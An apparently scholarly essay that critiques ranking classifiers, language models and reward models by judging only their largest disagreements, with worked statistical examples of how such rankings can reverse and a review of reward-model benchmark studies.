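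Feng and colleagues applied the method to language models and added a penalty for prompts that resemble those already chosen. Without the penalty, four of the ten writing prompts for one pair of models were about poetry. Luo and colleagues applied the method to reward models, after rescaling each model's scores to a common range.

These versions for classifiers, language models and reward models share one procedure:

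1. Collect a large pool of items without answers, and run all $n$ systems on all of them.
2. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, compute a distance $d_{ij}(x)$ between their outputs on every item $x$.
3. Keep the $k$ items with the largest distance, often with a rule that prevents the kept items from being too alike.
4. Ask a judge which of the two systems did better on each kept item.
5. Convert the results into one score per system, with a Bradley-Terry fit, an Elo update or a similar method.

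The judge needs to look at no more than $n(n-1)k/2$ items, however large the pool is. For 11 classifiers and $k = 30$, the limit is 1,650 images, and a twelfth classifier would raise it by 330. Wang et al. and Ma et al. therefore recommend making the pool as large as possible, since the extra items require no human effort.

If $k$ stays fixed, following this advice also moves the test further into the tail of the item population. With $k = 10$, growing the pool from 1,000 items to 100,000 takes the test from the most extreme 1% of items to the most extreme 0.01%. Enlarging a random sample, by contrast, brings it closer to the item population.

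### The argument from falsification

The argument for the method is based on the idea that comparing models means trying to falsify them. It has three premises: a better system is harder to falsify, the items on which systems disagree most are the most likely counterexamples, and the contests a system loses measure how easily it can be falsified. If all three hold, the system that loses least is the best.

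The first premise is flawed because falsification is all or nothing. One counterexample refutes a scientific law, but every AI system makes mistakes, so by that standard every system has already failed. A ranking requires degrees of failure, and how easily a search finds a system's errors depends on its worst ones. Suppose one system is wildly wrong on 1% of items and another is slightly wrong on 10%. A search for large differences will find the first system's errors sooner, even though it makes far fewer errors. Ma and colleagues describe such a case themselves, in which a model that is accurate almost everywhere but poor on a few corner cases attacks well and defends badly.

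Rare, severe errors are sometimes the ones that matter, which is a good reason to use the method. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to compare the perception systems of self-driving cars. But this changes the target quantity from average performance to something closer to worst-case performance. Ma and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether the two give the same order. They ran their competition on CSIQ, a set of 866 distorted images that all have human ratings, so they could also rank the 16 models by ordinary prediction error. The rank correlations with that order were 0.95 for aggressiveness and 0.94 for resistance.

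This is encouraging, but some of the gaps between models were probably easy to detect, because four of the 16 had access to the undistorted original and the rest did not. Ma and colleagues also compared their competition's rankings on CSIQ and on the larger pool and found correlations of only 0.62 and 0.73, so changing the pool affected the order more than changing the method did.

As for the second premise, a large difference between two outputs need not involve an error, since two good poems may have nothing in common. Even with photographs, Wang and colleagues found that exactly one of the two classifiers was right on only 53.5% of the selected images. Both were right on 32.9%, typically because the picture contained several objects, and both were wrong on 13.6%. The search also misses any case where two systems make the same mistake, because their outputs agree.

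The reply is that neither problem favours one system over the other. A tie wastes a judgment, and a shared mistake lowers both systems' accuracy equally. This is correct for items with right answers, as the next part shows. But it justifies sampling from all disagreements, while the method uses only the largest. In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer compared two spam filters by drawing at random from the emails on which they disagreed. This identified the better filter almost as often as their theoretically optimal rule. Across all their two-model comparisons, the optimal rule saved 70% to 90% of the labels that ordinary random testing needed. So an evaluator can get most of the savings without using only the largest disagreements.

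The third premise is the weakest. A record of five losses in ten contests doesn't show how many counterexamples there were. Ten contests can come from two systems that disagree on 10 items in 100,000 or from two that disagree on 30,000. Disagreement rates vary considerably even among good systems. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) compared the best classifiers on several data sets. Their performance differed by less than 5%, yet they disagreed on between 10.6% and 28.8% of instances, depending on the data set. A system's losses also depend on what its rivals get right, because an error that every system makes never counts as a loss.

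Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They say that the method measures models only relative to one another and should complement accuracy instead of replacing it. A simple calculation with three systems shows that the effects of particular opponents on a system's result need not even out, even when it is compared with all of them.

### Why disagreements suffice for two systems

If every item has a right answer, an evaluator can find the exact accuracy gap between two systems without checking any item on which they agree. Suppose a pool has $N$ items. Both systems are right on $R$ of them, only A is right on $W_A$, and only B is right on $W_B$. Their accuracies are $(R + W_A)/N$ and $(R + W_B)/N$, so

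$$\text{accuracy of A} - \text{accuracy of B} = \frac{W_A - W_B}{N}$$

Items that both systems get right cancel out of the gap between their scores, and items that both get wrong add to neither score. Every item counted in $W_A$ or $W_B$ is contested, and the evaluator can find the contested items by comparing outputs before anyone checks an answer. On questions with more than two possible answers, the systems may also give different wrong answers. Such an item is contested but doesn't affect the gap, because neither system gets it right.

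A random sample of the contested items works too. If there are $M$ contested items and the judge checks $m$ of them, of which A wins $w_A$ and B wins $w_B$, the estimated accuracy gap is

$$\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{w_A - w_B}{m}$$

Sawade and colleagues point out that this amounts to ordinary random testing on a smaller pool, so the labelling effort falls to $M/N$ of what it was. For the classifiers that disagreed on 10.6% to 28.8% of instances, it would fall by 71% to 89%.

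Suppose A and B answer 1,000 questions. They tie on 900, A alone is right on 60, and B alone is right on 40, so A is 2 percentage points more accurate. If the judge checks 50 questions drawn from all 1,000, the standard error of the estimated gap is 4.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 2-point gap. If the 50 are drawn from the 100 questions on which A and B differ, the standard error falls to 1.0 point.

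Now suppose the evaluator takes the ten largest disagreements instead, and B wins seven of them.

| Questions judged | A wins | B wins | Ties | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 900 | A ahead by 7 |
| The 100 contested | 60 | 40 | 0 | A ahead by 70 |
| The ten largest disagreements | 3 | 7 | 0 | B ahead by 147 |

The first two rows both rank A higher. Their gaps differ because one measures A's share of the points on a typical question, which is 51%, and the other measures its share on questions where the two systems disagree, which is 60%. The third row ranks the systems in the wrong order.

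Chance could produce such a result, but not often. Ten questions drawn at random from the contested 100 would give B seven or more wins about 5% of the time. The more worrying explanation is that the distance measure favours one system's errors. Perhaps B's mistakes are mostly near misses, such as the wrong breed of dog, while A makes fewer mistakes but some of them are wild. The search then picks up 7 of the 40 questions that only B gets right (17.5%), but only 3 of the 60 that only A gets right (5%). If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are these selection rates, with $s_A$ for the questions that A wins, then

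$$\frac{\text{A's selected wins}}{\text{B's selected wins}} = \frac{W_A}{W_B} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B} = \frac{60}{40} \times \frac{0.05}{0.175} = \frac{3}{7}$$

Selecting items by disagreement preserves the order of two systems if it is equally likely to pick either system's wins. Random sampling makes these rates equal on average, but taking the items with the largest distances does not guarantee this. In this example, the order reverses if the selection rate for A's wins, $s_A$, falls below two-thirds of the rate for B's wins, $s_B$. A smaller imbalance would reverse the order of more closely matched systems, which are also the ones for which people most want an efficient test. An evaluator could estimate the imbalance by judging a random sample of contested items alongside the extreme ones and comparing the win rates.

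Sawade and colleagues avoid the problem differently when outputs are numbers and nearly every item shows some difference. Under their simplified rules, they draw each item with a probability proportional to the difference between the two predictions, or to its square, and then weight each result by the inverse of that probability. The weights remove the bias towards large differences. No weighting can do this for a fixed list of the ten items with the largest differences, because the other items had no chance of being chosen.

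The exact result also depends on unselected items being true ties. Two identical answers always tie on an exam with an answer key, but a low distance between open-ended responses doesn't guarantee a tie. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can share almost every word but differ in the final number, making one right and the other wrong. Readers may prefer one of two essays even if both make the same points. Leaving out pairs of similar responses can therefore change the ranking, even if the judge sees all the other pairs.

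### When difficulty makes no difference

Contested items are usually harder or easier than the pool as a whole, and it might seem that this alone would distort the scores. Under one standard model of test results it does not. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each system an ability $\alpha$ and each item a difficulty $\beta$, and sets

$$P(\text{A is right on item } x) = \sigma(\alpha_A - \beta_x)$$

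The odds that A is right are then $e^{\alpha_A - \beta_x}$. If the two systems' results on an item are independent once its difficulty is given, the chance that only A is right is A's chance of being right times B's chance of being wrong. Dividing this by the same expression with the roles swapped gives a ratio of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{only A is right})}{P(\text{only B is right})} = \frac{e^{\alpha_A - \beta_x}}{e^{\alpha_B - \beta_x}} = e^{\alpha_A - \alpha_B}$$

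When exactly one of systems A and B gets an item right, the item's difficulty cancels, and the chance that A was right is $\sigma(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with abilities as scores, and Hamilton and colleagues include this derivation among their routes to the Bradley-Terry model. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) uses the same step to compare two test items through the people who got exactly one of them right, so that each person's ability cancels.

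In the table, A is one logit more able than B. The last column counts a tie as half a win for each.

| Difficulty | A right | B right | Exactly one right | A's share of those | Elo gap on those | Elo gap on all such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($\beta = -3$) | 98% | 95% | 6% | 73% | 174 | 10 |
| Medium ($\beta = 0$) | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% | 174 | 82 |
| Hard ($\beta = 3$) | 12% | 5% | 16% | 73% | 174 | 25 |

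An advantage of judging contested items is that the gap on them is 174 points whatever their difficulty, while the gap on all items ranges from 10 to 82, depending on how many ties there are. If the Rasch model were true and selection depended only on difficulty, each pair of systems could be compared on its own set of items and the results would still fit one set of scores.

The assumption of independence matters, though. Suppose systems A and B are so closely related that A correctly answers every question B does. Then B never wins an item on which the two disagree, and the fitted gap between them is infinite, however small the difference in accuracy. Real systems don't overlap this completely, but partial overlap also widens the fitted gap. This would be consistent with what Bakshi and colleagues found in Arena votes: the better of two related models won more often than expected from their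 results against other opponents.

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The usual extension of the Rasch model gives each item a positive discrimination $\lambda_x$, so that the chance of a right answer is $\sigma(\lambda_x(\alpha_A - \beta_x))$. The same division now leaves

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{only A is right})}{P(\text{only B is right})} = \lambda_x(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$$

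The better system still wins more of the contested items whatever their discrimination $\lambda_x$, but the size of its lead scales with $\lambda_x$. Suppose half the pool has a discrimination of 0.5 and half has 2, and every item's difficulty is midway between the abilities of A and B. If A is one logit more able, it leads by 203 Elo points on all the items that exactly one system gets right, and by 347 on those with a discrimination of 2. Items with high discrimination and suitable difficulty are also more likely to be contested (61% against 51% here), so even a random choice of contested items over-represents them.

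This kind of stretching can't reverse a comparison between two systems. With three or more, it can change the order if some pairs are stretched more than others, because the fit is a compromise between the pairs.

Reversals between two systems occur when some systems are better at particular items than their general ability implies. Write $\gamma_{Ax}$ for A's special advantage on item $x$, so that the chance of a right answer becomes $\sigma(\alpha_A + \gamma_{Ax} - \beta_x)$. The log-odds on a contested item are then

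$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ax} - \gamma_{Bx})$$

If A is generally half a logit better but B has a special advantage of 3 logits on some rare kind of question, then B wins 92% of the time when exactly one of them gets such a question right. A test made up only of these questions would put B 434 points ahead. A search for large disagreements could well find them, because special strengths and weaknesses are often why two good systems give very different answers. Avelar Menendez and colleagues' Arena results for different types of prompt suggest that language models have such strengths and weaknesses.

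### Each pair sits a different test

With more than two systems, even a fair choice of contested items for each pair can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose systems $i$, $j$ and $k$ answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Systems that are right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Only $i$ | 250 |
| Only $j$ | 70 |
| Only $k$ | 5 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 20 |
| $i$ and $k$ | 5 |
| $j$ and $k$ | 175 |
| All three | 300 |
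| None | 175 |

Adding up the rows gives accuracies of 57.5% for $i$, 56.5% for $j$ and 48.5% for $k$. We can compare each pair of systems on the questions that exactly one of them gets right.

| Pair | Contested questions | Result | Winner's share | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ against $j$ | 500 | 255–245 | 51% | 1 point |
| $i$ against $k$ | 450 | 270–180 | 60% | 9 points |
| $j$ against $k$ | 100 | 90–10 | 90% | 8 points |

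The more accurate system wins in every pair, as the identity for two systems implies. Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of contested questions for each pair, as the procedure prescribes, but that these are drawn at random, which it does not prescribe. The win rates are the same 51%, 60% and 90% as in the earlier example of misfit without a cycle, and the Bradley-Terry fit again reverses the top two systems, putting $j$ 72 Elo points above $i$, and $i$ 157 above $k$.

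The problem is not specific to the Bradley-Terry fit. For each pair of classifiers, Wang and colleagues divide each one's accuracy on the pair's images by the other's, then compute a ranking from the table of ratios. With these numbers, their method gives $j$ a score about 1.8 times $i$'s.

This happens because each pair is compared on a different set of questions. Systems $j$ and $k$ are both right or both wrong on 900 of the 1,000 questions, and $j$'s 90% win rate comes from the remaining 100. System $i$ has a larger lead over $k$ in accuracy, but its win rate is only 60%, because it disagrees with $k$ on 450 questions and is right on 60% of those. Giving both pairs the same number of contests discards the difference between 100 and 450 disagreements, so 90% counts as a much stronger result than 60% in the fit.

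System $j$ ranks first only because the comparison includes $k$, a related but slightly worse system. Without $k$, $i$ would rank first by 7 points. Adding opponents therefore does not necessarily make a ranking depend less on which opponents were chosen, since an opponent that resembles one system can add to the distortion.

Judging every contested question, so that pairs with more of them count for more, doesn't correct the ranking. The fit then uses 500, 450 and 100 contests, and $j$ still comes first, although its lead over $i$ shrinks to 24 points. This fit still leaves out the ties. If it includes all 1,000 questions for every pair, with a tie counting as half a win for each system, every pair has the same number of contests and a system's total score depends only on its accuracy. The order is then $i$, $j$, $k$, with $i$ about 3.5 points ahead of $j$ and 31 ahead of $k$. The evaluator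 can fill in most of those ties without a judge, because two systems that give the same answer must tie.

Another solution is to give all the systems the same contested questions. These are the 525 of the 1,000 on which at least one pair disagrees, which excludes only the questions that all three get right or all three get wrong. On this common set, $i$ gets 275 right, $j$ 265 and $k$ 185. Excluding the 300 questions that all three answer correctly lowers each total by 300, so the order and the differences in the number of right answers are the same as on the full pool. (If the systems that fail a question give different wrong answers, the judge has to check some extra questions, but these don't change the differences.) A random sample of the common set would estimate the same differences.

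Grading every system on a common set of selected questions requires a full answer to each question, which studies that use the method do not always collect. Wang and colleagues' annotators recorded only whether an image contained each of the two objects that the competing classifiers had named. When an image contained neither, they did not record what it showed, so those labels can't always be used to grade the other nine classifiers. The common set also grows with each new system, because each one disagrees with the others on some items, whereas the pairwise procedure is meant to require a fixed number of judgments per pair.

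## Reward models and language models ranked on their largest disagreements

Maximum-discrepancy selection can put two systems in the wrong order if it picks one system's errors more often than the other's. This is hard to detect from the competition alone. The ten reward models that Luo and colleagues compared are a useful case because most also have scores on a fixed benchmark, and the two rankings conflict.

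### How evaluators usually rank reward models

Evaluators mostly measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of prompts on which it gives its highest score to the response already known to be best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,865 prompts for this purpose, about 70% of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. The prompts fall into six groups, which cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five groups, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six group scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark as a test set.

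For the factual prompts, Malik and colleagues had two language models check the labels and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes items on which the better response is open to dispute. Luo and colleagues' competition does not filter items this way.

Developers want a reward model's benchmark score to predict how well it will work in use. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one that the user sees. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's ratings to train the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO. Testing every candidate reward model in these ways is expensive, so people rely on benchmarks.

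### Ten reward models in competition

Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from six public benchmarks to make them more varied and complex, then drew 1,000 prompts from the resulting pool. Five language models, drawn from a set of 20, answered each prompt, giving ten pairs of responses per prompt and 10,000 in all. For each pair of reward models, they kept the ten pairs of responses on which the two models' preferences differed most. The ten reward models form 45 pairs, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, made 450 comparisons. It had to choose one response each time, and a reward model won if it had preferred that response and its opponent had not. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to score the reward models, with a penalty too small to matter unless a score would otherwise be infinite.

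The last column of the table gives the RewardBench 2 scores that Malik and colleagues published for seven of the ten.

| Reward model | Competition score | Agreement with judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 0.753 | 65.3% | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
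| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.000 | 48.3% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | −0.507 | 36.7% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The scores are in natural logarithms, so the top model is 616 Elo points above the bottom one and should win 97% of their contests on items selected this way.

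Each agreement rate is the share of contests a reward model won, not its accuracy across all items. When two reward models prefer different responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the rates must average 50% if every item is contested. The ten rates average 49.9%. A reward model that is right on 95% of all items could still fall below 50% here if its opponents were usually right where they disagreed with it.

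Luo and colleagues read the agreement rate as a measure of absolute reliability, and they take its close match with the scores as a sign that the method is robust. But the match follows from the fit, which makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Under the fitted scores, the top model should win 91.6% of its contests and the bottom one 25.1%. The reported agreement rates are 91.6% and 24.9%, so the two columns contain the same information. (With ten items per pair, each model would have 90 contests, and 91.6% of 90 is not a whole number, so the published rates must come from some other number of contests.)

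### One family of models accounts for the reshuffle

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score in Malik and colleagues' list but comes last in the competition. The rank correlation across the seven reward models with both scores is −0.32, which is consistent with no relation given so few models.

Most of the conflict between the two rankings comes from the Skywork V2 family. Among the seven models, its three members rank first, second and fifth on RewardBench 2, but fifth, sixth and last in the competition. The other four keep the same order on both tests, except that the two Gemma models swap places. Models from one family often share training data, so this looks more like one surprising result than three separate ones.

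Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well such a model handles unfamiliar material. Malik and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. Scores on the first RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less correlated for other developers' models than for those Malik's team built, and the team suspects that the other developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

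Another explanation is that the two tests measure different abilities. Luo and colleagues print five sample items, and a Skywork V2 model loses on all of them. One item is about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses correctly explain that lemming suicide is a myth, but the V2 model scored the shorter one higher and the judge chose the more detailed one. Another item compares two poems for Women's Day. Luo and colleagues say some reward models are biased towards short answers, but a judge biased towards long answers would produce the same results.

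Most bad responses in RewardBench 2 are wrong, unsafe, off topic or break an instruction. A reward model could spot these very well and still disagree with the judge about which of two good answers is better. It would then rank first on one test and last on the other, even if both tests were accurate. Five hand-picked items can't show how common such cases are, but one could easily count how often the longer response won among the 450.

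### What the checks on the competition establish

To see whether the choice of judge mattered, Luo and colleagues gave 200 of the selected items to two other language models and to three researchers, who decided by majority. The language models agreed with one another on 94.5% to 96% of items and with the researchers on 92.5% to 94.5%, so the ranking depends little on which of these judges is used. This agreement also suggests that the items were contentious only among the reward models. That counts in favour of the competition, because a reward model that loses has usually chosen a response that people would reject too. The agreement doesn't rule out a preference for detail shared by all the judges.

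Another check varied the number of items per pair from 2 to 100. With five or more, the ranking closely matched the one from 100 items. The five largest disagreements are among the 100 largest, so the rankings share data, which weakens the test. The 100 items are also only the most extreme 1% of the 10,000 pairs of responses, so the result shows that the order is stable within that 1% but not whether it would hold on the other 99%. Feng and colleagues ran the same kind of check on language models and found rank correlations above 0.95 between the ten-prompt ranking and those from six or more prompts, again with overlapping data.

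The five repeated runs use fresh prompts, which avoids the overlap, but if the measure of disagreement favours some reward models, it would favour them in every run.

Random items could have produced less stable rankings because fewer of them separate the reward models, even if the largest disagreements have no special merit. Luo and colleagues used ten items per pair in both cases and attribute the instability to random items missing the meaningful disagreements. But if two reward models prefer the same response on 75% of items, only two or three of ten random items can separate them. Each reward model's record would then rest on about 22 contested items instead of 90, and the standard error of its share of wins would roughly double, from about 5 percentage points to about 11.

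A fairer control would draw ten items at random from those on which the two reward models prefer different responses, which would require the same 450 judgments. If the resulting rankings were as stable as those from the largest disagreements, there would be little reason to use the extremes. If they were stable but in a different order, the choice of extremes would explain part of the published ranking.

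### How the scaling decides which items are chosen

Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues convert each model's scores to a range from 0 to 1 before comparing them:

$$s' = \frac{s - \min}{\max - \min}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores that the reward model gave to any response in the data. A model's margin on an item is the difference between its converted scores for the two responses. The program searches for items on which two models' margins are furthest apart. When the models give different responses the higher score, the distance between their margins is the sum of the margins' sizes.

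A single odd response can change this conversion. Suppose reward models A and B both give scores over a 10-point range and disagree on two items.

| Item | A's margin in points | B's margin in points | Disagreement if both ranges are 10 | Disagreement if B's range is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: A is wrong, B is right | 6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Y: A is right, B is wrong | 1 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

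If the evaluator can collect only one judgment, the program picks item Y and B loses. If the pool then gains one garbled response that B scores 30 points below its lowest other score, B's range grows to 40 and its converted margins shrink to a quarter of their previous size. The program now picks item X and A loses, even though neither model's raw scores on the two items have changed.

The five sample items show how unequal the two contributions can be.

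| Subject of the prompt | Margin of the Skywork V2 model | Margin of its opponent | V2 model's share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lemming jumping off a cliff | 0.588 | 0.149 | 80% |
| A poem for Women's Day | 0.428 | 0.192 | 69% |
| Stopping an aggressive cat | 0.533 | 0.066 | 89% |
| AI in healthcare | 0.540 | 0.290 | 65% |
| Light from hot metals | 0.097 | 0.673 | 13% |

The V2 model had almost no preference in the item about hot metals, but it takes the same full loss there as in the other four, where it accounts for most of the disagreement. If V2 models generally spread their scores more widely over the converted range, most of the items selected for their contests would be ones where they had the strongest preferences. The strong preferences that an opponent contradicts are likely to include many of the V2 models' worst mistakes, while equally bad mistakes by an opponent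 with smaller margins would not be selected. The V2 family could then rank near the bottom without being worse on average. There are too few samples to show that this happened.

Replacing each model's scores with their ranks before computing the margins would remove the effect of outliers. Choosing contested items at random requires no common scale, because whether two reward models prefer different responses depends only on how each model orders them.

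### Earlier studies of language models

The idea of judging the most different responses was first applied to language models in 2023. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, wanted to spare annotators from judging ties. For each prompt, they measured how much two models' responses differed, using either the KL divergence or the cross-entropy of the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. They then sorted the prompts from the largest difference to the smallest.

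In comparisons between two sizes of the model Flan-T5, the top 20% of prompts by KL divergence produced 55% fewer ties than random prompts. The reduction was 22% for two sizes of the model Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, selecting prompts by KL divergence produced slightly more ties than random selection, while selecting by cross-entropy produced 10% fewer. Models from different families tie less often to begin with, so prompt selection has fewer ties to remove.

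Boubdir and colleagues checked whether the early judgments gave the same order as the full set of prompts. With prompts in random order, the first 30% of judgments put the wrong model ahead for both Flan-T5 and Dolly, while the sorted prompts gave the right order from early on. The Dolly result is weak evidence because the two Dolly model sizes were less than 6 Elo points apart on the full data, compared with 65 points for Flan-T5.

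This is a good check because it uses the result on all the prompts as its reference, so the item population stays the same. The sorting was also intended only to decide which prompts annotators see first, and an evaluator with more money can continue down the list until the full set is covered. Boubdir and colleagues warned that putting pronounced differences first may over-represent some challenges and under-represent areas where the models behave alike.

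The 2024 competition by Feng and colleagues, the source of the opening GSM8K example, went further by judging only the most different responses. It compared eight language models on four skills: scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding. For each skill, the researchers generated 30,000 prompts and selected ten for each pair of models, which gave 13 postgraduate volunteers 280 comparisons to make per skill.

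The overall order matched Arena's except in the last three places, giving a rank correlation of 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the eight models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo to Vicuna-13B, and most sensible tests would rank them roughly correctly. AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with a language model as judge, used quite different methods and still had a correlation of 0.90 with Arena's order.

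On the mathematics problems, Feng and colleagues also tried the two measures from Boubdir and colleagues' study. These are the rank correlations with GSM8K accuracy over seven models:

| How the prompts were chosen | Rank correlation with GSM8K accuracy | Top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar in meaning | 0.96 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| At random | 0.79 | GPT-4-Turbo |
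| Cross-entropy | 0.68 | ChatGLM3-6B |

The last three may differ only by chance, since the models' scores were close. Still, two of the three ways of looking for differences did little or no better than random choice, so the result for similarity in meaning doesn't hold for disagreement in general.

The writing prompts show how selection can change what a test measures. Most of the prompts the program selected asked for free-form writing, such as a short story or a holiday recipe. A search for dissimilar responses favors such prompts because even good answers to them differ. The judges tended to prefer longer, more detailed responses to these prompts. GPT-4-Turbo, which came first, wrote 455 words on average, and ChatGLM3-6B, which came last, wrote 221. The writing ranking may therefore reflect response length on open-ended prompts more than writing ability in general.

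Feng and colleagues repeated the writing competition with two other measures of similarity. At most one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, but the gap between first and last fell from 301 Elo points with the original measure to 182 and 115 with the others. The size of an Elo gap in such a competition therefore depends partly on the similarity measure.

### Judging a ranking by its use

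Feng and colleagues had GSM8K accuracy as an outside reference, but reward models have no equivalent that everyone accepts. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of ArmoRM on 4,500 of the items their method selected, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, so the items are evidently useful for training. But the experiment doesn't include a comparison with 4,500 random items, and it measures improvement on RewardBench 2, whose ranking conflicts with the competition's.

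A more direct way to judge a reward model is by the quality of the language models it helps to produce. For its *preference proxy evaluations*, LMArena's team collected 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and used each reward model to select preferred responses. The team then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's selections and put the copies on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes. The resulting paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

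Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question in a setting where the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as substitutes. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward a language model achieved by optimising the substitute. Accuracy on the first RewardBench had a rank correlation with this measure of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

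Wen and colleagues also found that the most useful test items depend on how the reward model will be used. For best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response was middling and the worse one poor. For PPO, which optimizes the language model further, the best items paired an excellent response with a middling one. This suggests choosing items by the quality of the responses, which the size of a disagreement between two reward models doesn't measure.

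### Best-of-N sampling and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each reward model chose one. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

This limits how well the competition could predict the same thing. If two rankings have a correlation of $r$ with each other, and the first has a correlation of $a$ with some outcome, then the second's correlation with that outcome is at most

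$$ra + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-a^2)}$$

The two scores correlate at $r = -0.32$ across the seven reward models that have both. If $a = 0.87$ held among these seven, the competition's order could have a correlation of at most 0.19 with best-of-N quality. But that value of $a$ comes from 113 models of very mixed quality, and a correlation usually weakens among models that are all good. If $a$ were 0.5 for these seven, the limit would rise to 0.66. Running the best-of-N test on Luo and colleagues' ten reward models would settle how well the competition's order correlates with best-of-N quality, and it requires no training.

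The results for PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. The language model scored 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the Tulu family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
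| Two from the Tulu family, trained on other kinds of prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the language model they were used to train. Among the 14 that scored about 50 or more, the rank correlation between benchmark score and training result was −0.72. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. If so, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer, whichever items it uses.

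Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in ways that matter in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B scored 88.5, and they were just as close on two other benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same language model. The language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even though the reward kept rising. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B.

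A random sample of the items on which these two reward models disagree would not have separated them, because models with nearly equal accuracy are each right on nearly the same number of those items. The largest disagreements might have separated them if RRM-32B's errors were rarer but more severe. Lai and colleagues did not test this.

Whether a severe error does any harm depends on how likely the language model is to run into it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified form of training in which each output $y$ has a number, its logit, that determines its probability $\pi(y)$. In the simplest case, the logit changes at the rate

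$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for the output and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. An error of 0.9 in the reward for an output with a probability of 0.001 changes this rate by about 0.0009. An error of only 0.05 for an output with a probability of 0.2 changes it by almost ten times as much. A competition that looks for the largest errors would find the first and miss the second.

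The effect of a rare error stays small only for a limited time. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the probability of the output has to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. A reward model that greatly overrates a strange kind of response could therefore still do damage in long training, which is a reason to search for large errors after all. Other errors can help. If a mediocre response is likely and an excellent one is rare, scoring the mediocre one too low can keep the language model from learning to produce it instead of the excellent one. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

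The responses in Luo and colleagues' pool come from 20 language models, so many of them may be ones that a particular model in training would rarely write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead for this reason. Wen and colleagues found no consistent gain from taking the responses from the language model to be trained. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling.

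## Choosing items that a particular system fails

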